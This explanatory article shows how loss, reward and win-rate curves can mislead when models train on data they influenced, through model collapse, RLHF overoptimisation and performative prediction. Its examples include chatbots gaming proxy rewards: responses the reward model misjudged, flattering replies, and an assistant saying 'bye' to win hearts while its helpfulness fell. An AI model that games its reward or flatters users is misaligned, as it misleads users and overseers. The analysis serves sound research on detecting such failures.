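# Why stable training metrics can mislead when a model learns from data it has influenced

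## How models come to learn from data they influenced, and what training metrics measure

Self-influenced data are training or evaluation data whose content, selection or labels depend on a model's own earlier outputs. A language model may learn from web pages that an earlier version of it wrote, or from people's ratings of its replies. A bank's risk model learns from loans whose terms it helped to set. Developers track such training mainly through loss, reward and win rate. These metrics can improve because the model is getting better, but they can also hold steady or improve while it gets worse at the job people want done, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

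*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which play characters that users create. After each version, the team gathered conversations from users and staff, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, trained a scoring model on those choices, and trained the next chatbot to earn high scores. Before a release, they checked how often the scoring model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. On user conversations, the twelfth version's replies scored higher 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. The team had kept the test conversations completely separate from the training ones.

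Then Meta ran a seven-day trial, assigning users at random to the old version or the new one. Engagement depth, the average activity among active users, fell by 2.9%. One curve had already shown a sign of trouble. On conversations from internal testers, the scoring model rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce responses that the scoring model couldn't judge reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. By Meta's measure, the process as a whole worked, since seven of the eight versions after the public launch raised engagement. But engagement doesn't measure whether a chatbot is truthful or good for the user.

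### Four routes into the data

The plainest route is text that a model wrote and that developers later train on. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data as a mixture. If $p^*$ is the real distribution, $p_t$ the model after round $t$, and $\lambda$ the synthetic share, the next model learns from

$$(1-\lambda)\,p^* + \lambda\,p_t .$$

A round is one cycle of generating data with the current model and training the next model on it. At $\lambda = 1$ the loop is closed, meaning that all the data in every round come from earlier versions of the model. Heavy reuse of model-generated data can cause model collapse, in which models lose rare cases, diversity and accuracy over successive rounds. Sampling settings that favour the most likely words also drop unusual cases before the next round begins.

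A model can also influence data by grading them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) discusses this for search engines. Developers tune a search system using a language model's relevance judgements, then measure the result with the same model, and the score rises without a matching gain for users. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends human annotation, with a check on whether people rank the competing systems in the same order as the model does. The feedback is more direct when a model grades its own answers, because the grader and the system being graded are no longer separate.

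A model still influences its training data when people supply the labels, because they can only rate what the model shows them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and picked the better of two replies at each turn, and for about five weeks the team retrained roughly weekly on the new choices. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant. But when researchers gave the scoring model two answers they had written about US presidential elections, one an honest "I don't know" and the other fluent but subtly wrong, it scored the wrong one much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because its training had included only text written by models. The labels were also flawed, since crowdworkers often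 favoured replies containing web links that did not work. Raters may also reward flattery, a problem that drew wide public attention with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The fourth route is through the model's effect on the outcomes it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome. For example, a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates them as risky, and the extra cost causes them to default. In hospitals, acting on a forecast can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. A warning that a patient will soon be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that prevents it, and a model retrained on that outcome will underestimate the risk for patients who get no such care. A forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after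 which the patient dies and the forecast is recorded as correct. Repeated retraining may produce a performatively stable model, meaning one that would stay the same if retrained on the data it induces, but a model can meet this definition without being good.

### Loss, entropy, KL divergence and perplexity

Suppose that people who give a one-word weather report write "sun" half the time, "rain" a quarter of the time and "snow" a quarter of the time. That is $p^*$. A model, $q$, gives the three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of minus the log probability it gives to the words people actually write:

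$$-(0.5\ln 0.8 + 0.25\ln 0.1 + 0.25\ln 0.1) \approx 1.26 .$$

Lower is better, but zero is out of reach here because people's reports vary. A model that matched $p^*$ exactly would score 1.04. That floor is the entropy of $p^*$, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The remaining 0.22 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting data of one distribution with another:

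$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p^*(x)\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{q(x)} .$$

Cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Loss can therefore fall because the data became easier to predict or because the model improved.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 3.54, and the best possible value is 2.83. A perplexity of 3.54 means the model's average loss is the same as if it were guessing uniformly among about 3.5 words. Large language models use the same arithmetic on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model gives each token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it, and that training lowers the sum of the negative log probabilities.

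### Supervised training and RLHF

In supervised training, developers pair inputs with the outputs they want. The training algorithm computes the loss on a batch of these examples, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch. Developers first train language models this way on enormous amounts of text, using the next token as the desired output. A falling loss means that the model is getting better at predicting that text, whether or not the text is accurate.

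Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks where nobody can write down the ideal output but people can say which of two they prefer. One round has three steps, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeats again and again in its experiments. First the policy, the model in training, writes answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better of two. This gives a preference pair. The chosen answer need not be correct; as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Next, developers train a reward model to give every answer a score $r$, such that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

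$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}} .$$

A gap of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score means nothing on its own. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise

$$\text{average reward} - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

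where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the policy from before this step. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The reward model learned from answers that resembled the starting policy's, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away. The penalty limits the distance. It carries no information about whether the move was a good one.

The reward curve that developers watch during this last step plots the reward model's average score for the policy's current answers. That score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the real goal. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, with 50% as a tie. If the judge is the reward model, the win rate is nearly the reward curve in different units. Bai and colleagues give conversion formulas and treat reward scores, win rates and Elo ratings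 (the scale used in chess) as interchangeable. A team that reports a rising reward and a rising reward-model win rate therefore has roughly one piece of evidence. Before Meta's public launch, Nie and colleagues compared each new version with the previous one using both human judges and the reward model. People preferred the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. Both measures favoured the newer version each time, but some of the improvements were very small by the human measure.

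### What a held-out split can catch

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, including their accidental details, so its training score can be misleadingly high. Developers normally guard against this by holding some data out of training, because the model cannot have memorised examples it never received. A good training score with a poor held-out score indicates overfitting.

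The same thing happens when developers use one test set too often to choose between systems. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), an automated search produced candidate versions of the program around a video-understanding model, and the winner of each run was the candidate with the best validation accuracy. When the search received richer feedback, the winners' validation accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.1%, while their accuracy on a separate held-out set fell from 66.5% to 65.7%. That drop is within the confidence intervals, but the held-out set also revealed stronger evidence of the problem. The gap between validation and held-out accuracy averaged two to three points across the search's candidates and about zero for hand-written ones.

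In ordinary distribution shift, a model has learned its training distribution properly but is used on data from somewhere else. Detecting this requires a different check, which is to test the model on data from other sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One scored an AUC of 0.997 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) on held-out examples from the same datasets as its training data, but 0.912 on whole datasets left out of training. The held-out examples didn't reveal the problem because they shared the training data's quirks. The classifier had not caused the difference between the datasets.

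A model that influences its own training data causes a shift in that data. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish outside shifts, such as an ageing patient population, from shifts caused by deploying a model, such as when follow-up care breaks the old link between a patient's condition and readmission. A random split into training and test sets cannot reveal the second kind, because both sets carry the same influence. For example, if a lender's records cover only the loans it approved, both sets lack the applicants it refused.

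The weather example shows how badly this can go. Let the model that overuses "sun" write the data, and hold out part of its output as a test set. These are the losses for that model and for one that matches people exactly:

| Model | Loss on people's reports | Loss on the drifted model's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Drifted (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.26 | 0.64 |

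When the held-out test set comes from inside the loop, the drifted model scores better on it than the model that is more accurate on real reports. The drifted model's loss on this test set is even lower than the loss a perfect model could get on real reports. No training examples have leaked into the test set, and a larger test set would only give a more precise measure of how well each model fits the loop's data.

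Feedback from real people can fail in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would receive a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not been directly trained to win hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. They then trained the assistant on this reward, mixed with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them from live users, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages with a goodbye had been twice as likely as average to get one.

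That is overoptimisation rather than overfitting. The reward model predicted more hearts, and new users did leave more hearts, so no held-out set of hearts could have shown a problem. Lambert explains that in overfitting, the training and test scores measure the same task on different data, while in overoptimisation the policy really does improve on the proxy, but the proxy diverges from the goal. Han and colleagues noticed the problem from a second score, given by a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences, and from people reading the replies.

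These failures occur together in real systems. Nie and colleagues describe their twelfth version as overfitting to user traffic, but training the chatbot against the reward model led it to produce responses that the reward model scored unreliably. Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on preferences up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.5% of December's, where guessing would give 50%. The chatbot, the product and possibly the users had changed in between, and the figures do not separate the effects of these changes.

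Scores from inside a loop sometimes carry over, as they did for Anthropic's weekly rounds and for most of Meta's releases. The evidence has to establish under what conditions a good score on self-influenced data indicates anything about performance against outside ground truth, meaning labels, measurements or checks whose values do not depend on the model in training.

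## Theory: what loss on self-generated data can and cannot show

For cross-entropy loss, part of the answer follows from its split into entropy and KL divergence. Suppose a developer generates text with a model $p_t$ and trains the next model, $p_{t+1}$, on that text. The new model's loss on text from $p_t$ is

$$ H(p_t)+\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Its loss on real text is

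$$H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{t+1}).$$

The real distribution, $p^*$, doesn't appear in the own-data loss, which depends on how varied the old model's output is and how closely the new model copies it. This loss can fall because the copy got better or because the output got less varied, and neither change has to bring the model closer to $p^*$. In the real-data loss, $H(p^*)$ is a constant, so any change in the loss comes from a change in the model's distance from $p^*$.

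A developer can still use own-data loss to estimate how far the model moved in a round. The average negative log-probability that the old model assigns to its own samples estimates $H(p_t)$. Subtracting this from the loss leaves the KL term, which measures the size of the move but not whether it was towards $p^*$ or away from it. A drop in entropy is ambiguous too, because a model whose output is more varied than real text improves by becoming less varied.

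### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Suppose the real data follow a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In each round, a program draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits the next curve to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. On average, the new variance is slightly smaller than the current one, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the current curve's mean. With $n$ samples, the expected variance is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each round. After 100 rounds, it is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$.

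A Gaussian with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$. If its mean is still 0, its loss on the real data is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\tfrac{1}{2v}$. These are the values in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural:

| | Start | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.37 |
| Loss on the model's own data | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Loss on real data | 1.42 | 1.78 |

The own-data figures leave out the KL term, which is only about 0.01 in each round. Each model is a very close copy of the one before it, but the small errors add up over the rounds.

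The table also leaves out the random drift of the mean. After 100 rounds, the mean's expected squared distance from zero is 0.63, exactly the variance that the curve has lost. Counting this drift raises the loss on real data to about 2.65. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that this equality also holds when each new Gaussian is fitted to a growing pool of old and new data.

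A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs with large variances pull the average up. The median run ends with a variance near 0.13. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, study a version in which the mean is known and the expected variance never shrinks. They simulated 10,000 runs with 100 samples per round. The variance had fallen below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds, and in over 70% after 500. The largest variance passed 10,000, and in theory the expected squared error grows without limit. So most runs lose nearly all their variety, while a few runs with very large variances dominate the average error. Xu and colleagues argue for defining collapse by what a single run will probably do, since nobody can afford to train a large language model thousands of times.

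### How a rare outcome disappears

Suppose 1% of real weather reports mention hail. The probability that a random sample of 100 reports never mentions it is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. If that happens, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives hail a probability of zero. It never writes about hail, so no later model in a closed loop can learn about it.

A test set from the old model could still reveal the problem in the round where it happens, because the old model mentions hail 1% of the time. One round later, test data from inside the loop contain no hail. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that a learner can lose knowledge with no immediate change in its performance.

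A model that rules out hail has infinite loss on real reports, but language models seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero. If the model gives hail a probability of one in a million and otherwise matches people's reports, its average loss on real data is only about 0.08 nats above the minimum. A developer with real data can therefore still miss the change unless they check rare cases separately.

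Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that a closed loop with a fixed sample size always ends with a single outcome. They analyse next-word prediction in one fixed context, where the best-fitting model reproduces how often each word followed that context. Their measure of variety is equivalent to the chance that two independent draws from the model differ. On average, it is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each round, as the Gaussian's variance is. The chance that a given word is the last one left equals its original probability. Hail, which starts at 1%, therefore has a 99% chance of vanishing and a 1% chance of becoming the only weather in the model's output.

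Geneticists call this process drift. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation of a finite population inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, and eventually one variant takes over even if it has no advantage. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws this parallel, treating each round of training as a generation.

The process can be slow. For the earlier example of sun, rain and snow at 50%, 25% and 25%, with 100 reports per round, the formulas of Seddik and colleagues give an expected time to a single outcome of between 94 and about 6,200 rounds. Their simulations suggest that this time grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, as the formulas' lower limit does. Training on output from several recent models still led to a single outcome, but later. When the researchers instead drew the data from the original source and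 all past models, only one of 100 runs had reached a single outcome after 500 rounds, even with ten samples per round.

The two losses tend to separate because of sampling noise. When a model copies sample frequencies, its new probabilities equal the old ones plus random fluctuations that average to zero. These fluctuations lower entropy on average because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, and they raise the loss on real data on average because that loss is convex.

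### Sampling, capacity and bias

The errors discussed so far come from finite samples. Limited model capacity is a second source of error. Shumailov and colleagues named both sources in earlier work on collapse, but Seddik and colleagues leave capacity out of their analysis. Suppose the real data form two separate peaks and the model can only represent one. Its best fit is a broad hump with much of its probability in the gap between them. If the model then trains on unlimited data from itself, it reproduces the hump perfectly, so its loss on that data is as low as it can be even though the original error remains.

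Biased sampling damages the model in every round, even with unlimited data. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words likelier. Suppose a model of the weather reports starts out exactly right, then trains each round on unlimited samples of its own output at temperature 0.9. After ten rounds, it assigns sun a probability of 78%, and rain and snow 11% each. Its entropy has fallen from 1.04 to 0.67, while its loss on people's reports has risen from 1.04 to 1.24. For a Gaussian, the same temperature cuts the variance by 10% a round, ten times the expected reduction from fitting to 100 samples.

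Bias can also come from the way a model learns or generates. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in image generators that remove noise step by step. One of them, truncation, is enough on its own to make the models drift steadily away from real data, even when each round includes some fresh real data.

Xu and colleagues describe repeated training as a random walk in which sample size sets the length of each step and the fitting method sets its direction. They compare two ways of refitting the mean of a Gaussian with known variance 1. The first averages 100 samples, and the second averages 200 samples and adds a constant of about 0.07. Both have an expected squared error of 0.01 per round, but the first method's errors vary randomly in direction and partly cancel over many rounds, while the constant in the second shifts the estimate in the same direction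 every round.

The variance never changes, so the entropy term stays at 1.42, and the KL term is 0.005 in every round under both methods. A developer would therefore see the same flat own-data loss for both. But if both start from the right mean, the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 1 for the unbiased method and about 50 for the biased one, and the losses on real data are 1.9 and 26.7. Checking for a drop in variety wouldn't reveal this error, since the variance stays constant.

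More synthetic data can control the random part. If every round uses the same sample size, the expected squared error of the unbiased mean grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the sample doubles each round, the total never exceeds twice the error of the original fit to real data. Xu and colleagues show that for a broad class of unbiased methods, increasing the sample size somewhat faster than the number of rounds is enough. The biased method above, whose bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, needs the sample size to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds. No schedule of sample sizes works if the bias is the same at every sample size.

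With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and unbiased sampling, all of these errors disappear, and the model in a closed loop stops changing because each new model exactly matches the data generated by the old one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives this as a special case of a result on mixed data. If the loop starts with the drifted weather model, which gives sun an 80% probability, the loss on its own data stays at 0.64 and the starting error never shrinks.

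### How fresh real data shrink the error

Hardt then adds a steady supply of real text. His paper is mainly about predictions that change outcomes, and treats language models trained on their own output as another case of the same feedback. A model that fits the mixed data exactly equals $(1-\lambda)\,p^*+\lambda\,p_t$, where $\lambda$ is again the synthetic share. Subtracting $p^*$ gives

$$p_{t+1}-p^*=\lambda\,(p_t-p^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t-p^*=\lambda^t\,(p_0-p^*).$$

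The error in every probability halves about every seven rounds at 90% synthetic data, and every 69 rounds at 99%. The error still goes to zero if the fresh share shrinks towards zero over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite. A share of $1/t$ in round $t$ is enough, but $1/t^2$ is not.

During this recovery, a model's loss on its own data can rise even as the model improves. Suppose the model that gives sun an 80% probability is retrained with 10% real reports in each round. After ten rounds it gives sun 60%, and its loss on people's reports has fallen from 1.26 to 1.06. A developer watching only the loss on its training data would think the training was going badly, because that loss rises from 0.70 to 0.95 as the data become more varied again.

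Developers may also keep everything, adding each round's real and generated text to a growing pool. If each round adds $r$ units of real data and $g$ units of generated data, Hardt shows that the error eventually shrinks in proportion to

$$t^{-r/(r+g)} .$$

This is far slower. At 10% fresh data, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The table gives the share of the starting error that remains, assuming that the original pool is as large as one round's additions:

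| Fresh share of new data | Latest batch only: 10 rounds | Latest batch only: 100 rounds | Full pool: 10 rounds | Full pool: 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 34% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 81% | 66% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 98% | 96% |

A pool is slow to recover because it retains the early models' mistakes, which new real data can only dilute. Under Hardt's assumption of unlimited samples, this seems to favour discarding old data. With limited samples, old data also helps average out random error, which is a reason to keep it.

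### How much synthetic data finite samples allow

Turgeman and Tirer study the growing pool with finite samples. Real and generated numbers enter it unlabelled, and each round fits a Gaussian to the whole pool. They prove that the fitted curve converges to the real one if and only if

$$\sum_t \frac{\text{real data added in round } t}{\text{size of the pool after round } t}=\infty ,$$

where the top of the fraction is an expected amount. Hardt has the same condition for language data. Any fixed fresh share satisfies it, however small. With batches of equal size, a fresh share that shrinks like $1/\ln t$ also does, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ doesn't.

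The speed of convergence depends on whether most of the new data are synthetic. Below half, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the pool, as with purely real data. Above half, it falls as $N^{-2(1-\lambda)}$. This is the square of Hardt's rate, which suggests that sampling noise limits the speed when real data are in the majority, and old errors in the pool limit it otherwise. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data at 90% synthetic and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 99%, so eventual convergence is of little use to someone who will train only ten models. In one simulation that began with 20 real samples and added ten per round, the error at 90% synthetic rose by 25% before it began to fall.

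Even with no fresh data, the pool keeps the squared error of the mean from exceeding twice its value after the first fit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had found that error stays bounded when data accumulate, and this result gives a precise bound for Gaussians. In a closed loop that discards old samples, errors can keep accumulating.

Laws on data retention can force a company to discard old records. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies this case by combining a new batch of real data with a batch from the latest model in each round. The developer can tell the two batches apart and chooses how much weight to give the real one. With 100 synthetic samples per round, the expected squared error in the estimate of a Gaussian's variance grows without limit unless the real batch gets more than about 1% of the weight.

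Above that threshold, synthetic data can improve the estimates. When the two batches are equally large, the best weight on real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run squared error of the mean is then 0.618 times the error from using the new real batch alone. Pooling the batches without weights gives a factor of 0.667. The improvement is possible because the previous model retains information from real samples that the developer no longer has. Since each round discards the older real data, some error remains at any fixed weight.

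Seddik and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about a loop that reuses the same $N$ real samples every round and adds $n$ samples from the latest model. They bound how far later models can move from the first, and infer that synthetic data should be exponentially scarcer than real data. With a million real samples in one context and 65 possible next characters, their bound guarantees a total shift in probability of at most 0.1 only for fewer than ten synthetic samples.

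That number comes from a loose bound and isn't a real limit on synthetic data. The synthetic samples make up $n/(N+n)$ of the training set, so they can't shift the probabilities by more than $2n/(N+n)$ in total. This simpler bound allows over 50,000 synthetic samples for the same tolerance. Another theorem in the same paper shows that with a large real dataset, the model keeps nearly all its variety even when synthetic samples far outnumber real ones. In a test with small language models trained on Shakespeare, the predictions drifted further each round when the models trained on synthetic text alone, but stayed stable when real text was mixed in.

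Mathematicians have proved that many simple models have similar protection. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists results for linear and Gaussian models, kernel methods, generalised linear models, maximum-likelihood estimation and softmax classifiers. The guarantees vary, and the one for maximum-likelihood estimation on accumulated data depends on the initial real sample growing, according to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026).

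### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that synthetic data can cause collapse even when it makes up 1% of a training set, and that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent it. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the paper uses "collapse" to mean that adding more data stops improving the model. That is a weaker condition than losing all variety, and a model that meets it may still be very good.

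They analyse linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from $d$ input features. Most of the training labels follow the true rule plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A fraction $\lambda$ come from a synthetic source that uses a slightly wrong rule, whose average squared error is $c^2$. With $n$ training examples in total, many more than there are features, the error on real data is approximately

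$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n}+\lambda^2c^2 .$$

More data shrink the $\sigma^2 d/n$ term towards zero but do not change $\lambda^2c^2$, because new synthetic examples contain the same error. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 10% gives a floor of 0.01. The two terms are equal at 100 examples per feature, and beyond that, more data reduce the loss only slightly. At a 1% share, the floor is 0.0001, which matters only from around 10,000 examples per feature. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but the best weight approaches zero as real data become plentiful.

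This is consistent with Hardt's result. After one round, his model's error is $\lambda$ times the starting error, so its squared error is $\lambda^2$ times the starting squared error, as in the floor above. The error then shrinks again in Hardt's loop because the improved model generates the next synthetic batch. But the main theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues covers a single round of training, and the source's error stays the same however many examples it supplies.

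The paper also considers a loop in which each trained model becomes the source for the next. Feeding the formula's result back in as the new $c^2$ makes the error settle near

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d/n}{1-\lambda^2},$$

if synthetic labels are as noisy as real ones. The floor has gone, and more data help again. At 90% synthetic data, the error is 5.3 times that of a model trained on $n$ real examples. Training only on each round's real 10% would make it ten times as large, so here the synthetic data are useful, as they were for He and colleagues.

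The optimistic results therefore differ from the pessimistic one in whether the synthetic source improves between rounds. Strong model collapse applies to a developer who keeps reusing the output of one old model, or whose sampling settings or grader introduce the same bias every time. Fresh real data limit such a bias but can't remove it while the synthetic share stays fixed.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested their prediction on GPT-2, a small language model. They trained one copy on simple children's stories, had it write new ones from the same openings, and trained further models on mixtures of both. Even moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed improvement on held-out original stories. They expected improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment showed a delay but no clear plateau. A larger language model had written the original stories, so the "real" data was closer to the test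 data but not written by people. In their theory and in tests with small networks, poor synthetic data could harm larger models more, though the effect reversed in some ranges of model and dataset size.

At larger scale, the type of synthetic text seems to matter a lot. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that one round of training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily harm performance on validation data. Most of the benefits came from mixing rephrased versions of existing documents with natural text. Textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when most of the mixture was natural. One possible explanation from the formula is that rephrasing keeps much of the original document's content, which would make $c^2$ small, while a textbook written from scratch depends more on what the generating model has learned.

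## Theory: why a model that retraining leaves unchanged may still be a bad one

When a language model trains on its own text, the real distribution $p^*$ stays the same, and a developer with real text can still measure the model's distance from it. But a model that sets loan terms or guides medical treatment changes the outcomes it predicts, so the distribution it should match depends on the model in use. Such a model can fit its own data as well as possible, and stay the same through any number of retraining rounds, even though another model would have led to better results.

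Economists knew this problem long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any influential forecast and so invalidate it. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can influence events and still come true. Suppose a pollster publishes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and the actual share varies continuously with the published figure. The actual share can't be below a published 0% or above a published 100%, so the two must be equal at some figure in that range.

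### Stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the problem into a theory of machine learning. They describe a model by its parameters, $\theta$, and introduce a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that arise once that model is in use. Performative risk is the model's expected loss on those data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

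where $z$ is an example and $\ell$ is the loss. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model, $\theta_S$, has the lowest loss on the data that it induces itself:

$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, and optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that model's use would produce. A developer can therefore check stability with current data by retraining and seeing whether the loss falls. But as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, current data generally contain no information about how another model would perform once in use.

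Neither property implies the other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of biased coin whose tosses respond to predictions. For one kind, the model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$, and the actual probability is $0.5+\mu+b\theta$. Here $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. The other kind is biased towards tails in the same way. If the loss is squared error, the stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-b)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=\mu/(1-2b)$. With $\mu=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, the results for the first kind of coin are:

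| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of heads | 64.3% | 75% |
| Actual chance of heads | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Squared error | 0.230 | 0.225 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions. These make the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Retraining the model on the data it has influenced would make it more accurate about those data but raise its performative risk.

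"Optimal" means only that the model has the lowest loss. If heads meant that a borrower defaults, the optimal model would achieve its lower loss partly by causing extra defaults among high-risk borrowers.

### When repeated retraining converges

Suppose that in each round a developer finds the model with the lowest loss on data from the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges under a condition on three quantities:

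- Sensitivity, $b$, limits how strongly the model affects the data. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, their data distributions differ by at most $b$. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, $L$, limits how strongly the data affect training. If an example changes by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most $L$.
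- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the least amount by which that slope rises for each unit of movement in the parameters. It ensures that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if $b<\gamma/L$. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differ by at most $bd$, so the slopes of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most $Lbd$. Moving the parameters by at most $Lbd/\gamma$ cancels that difference, so after retraining the two models are at most $\rho d$ apart, where $\rho=bL/\gamma$. The condition $b<\gamma/L$ means that $\rho<1$, so retraining leads to the same model from every starting point, and its distance from that model shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^t$.

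Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is $y=b\theta$. When $y$ is positive, the best choice of $\theta$ is −1, which makes $y$ negative, and then the best choice is 1. The model alternates between these two values forever, however weak the feedback. This happens because the loss is linear in $\theta$ and therefore not strongly convex.

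Thresholds can cause the same trouble. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the model predicts 0.5 or less, and 0 if it predicts more. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and no single prediction is stable. School decisions often have this form. For example, a school may give extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the difficulty by choosing at random among past models. In the threshold example, a developer could retrain on all outcomes so far instead of only the latest ones. The predictions would settle near one half, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. About half the outcomes would be 1 and the rest 0, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on them than a random choice among the past models.

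Their general result uses regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. If the average regret per round goes to zero, a random mixture of the models becomes stable, whatever the distribution map. Common methods, including gradient descent on convex losses, reduce average regret in this way. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines whether the problem is intractable once $\rho$ reaches 1, and Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that it can be PPAD-hard when $\rho$ is above 1. Computer scientists believe that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient general solution.

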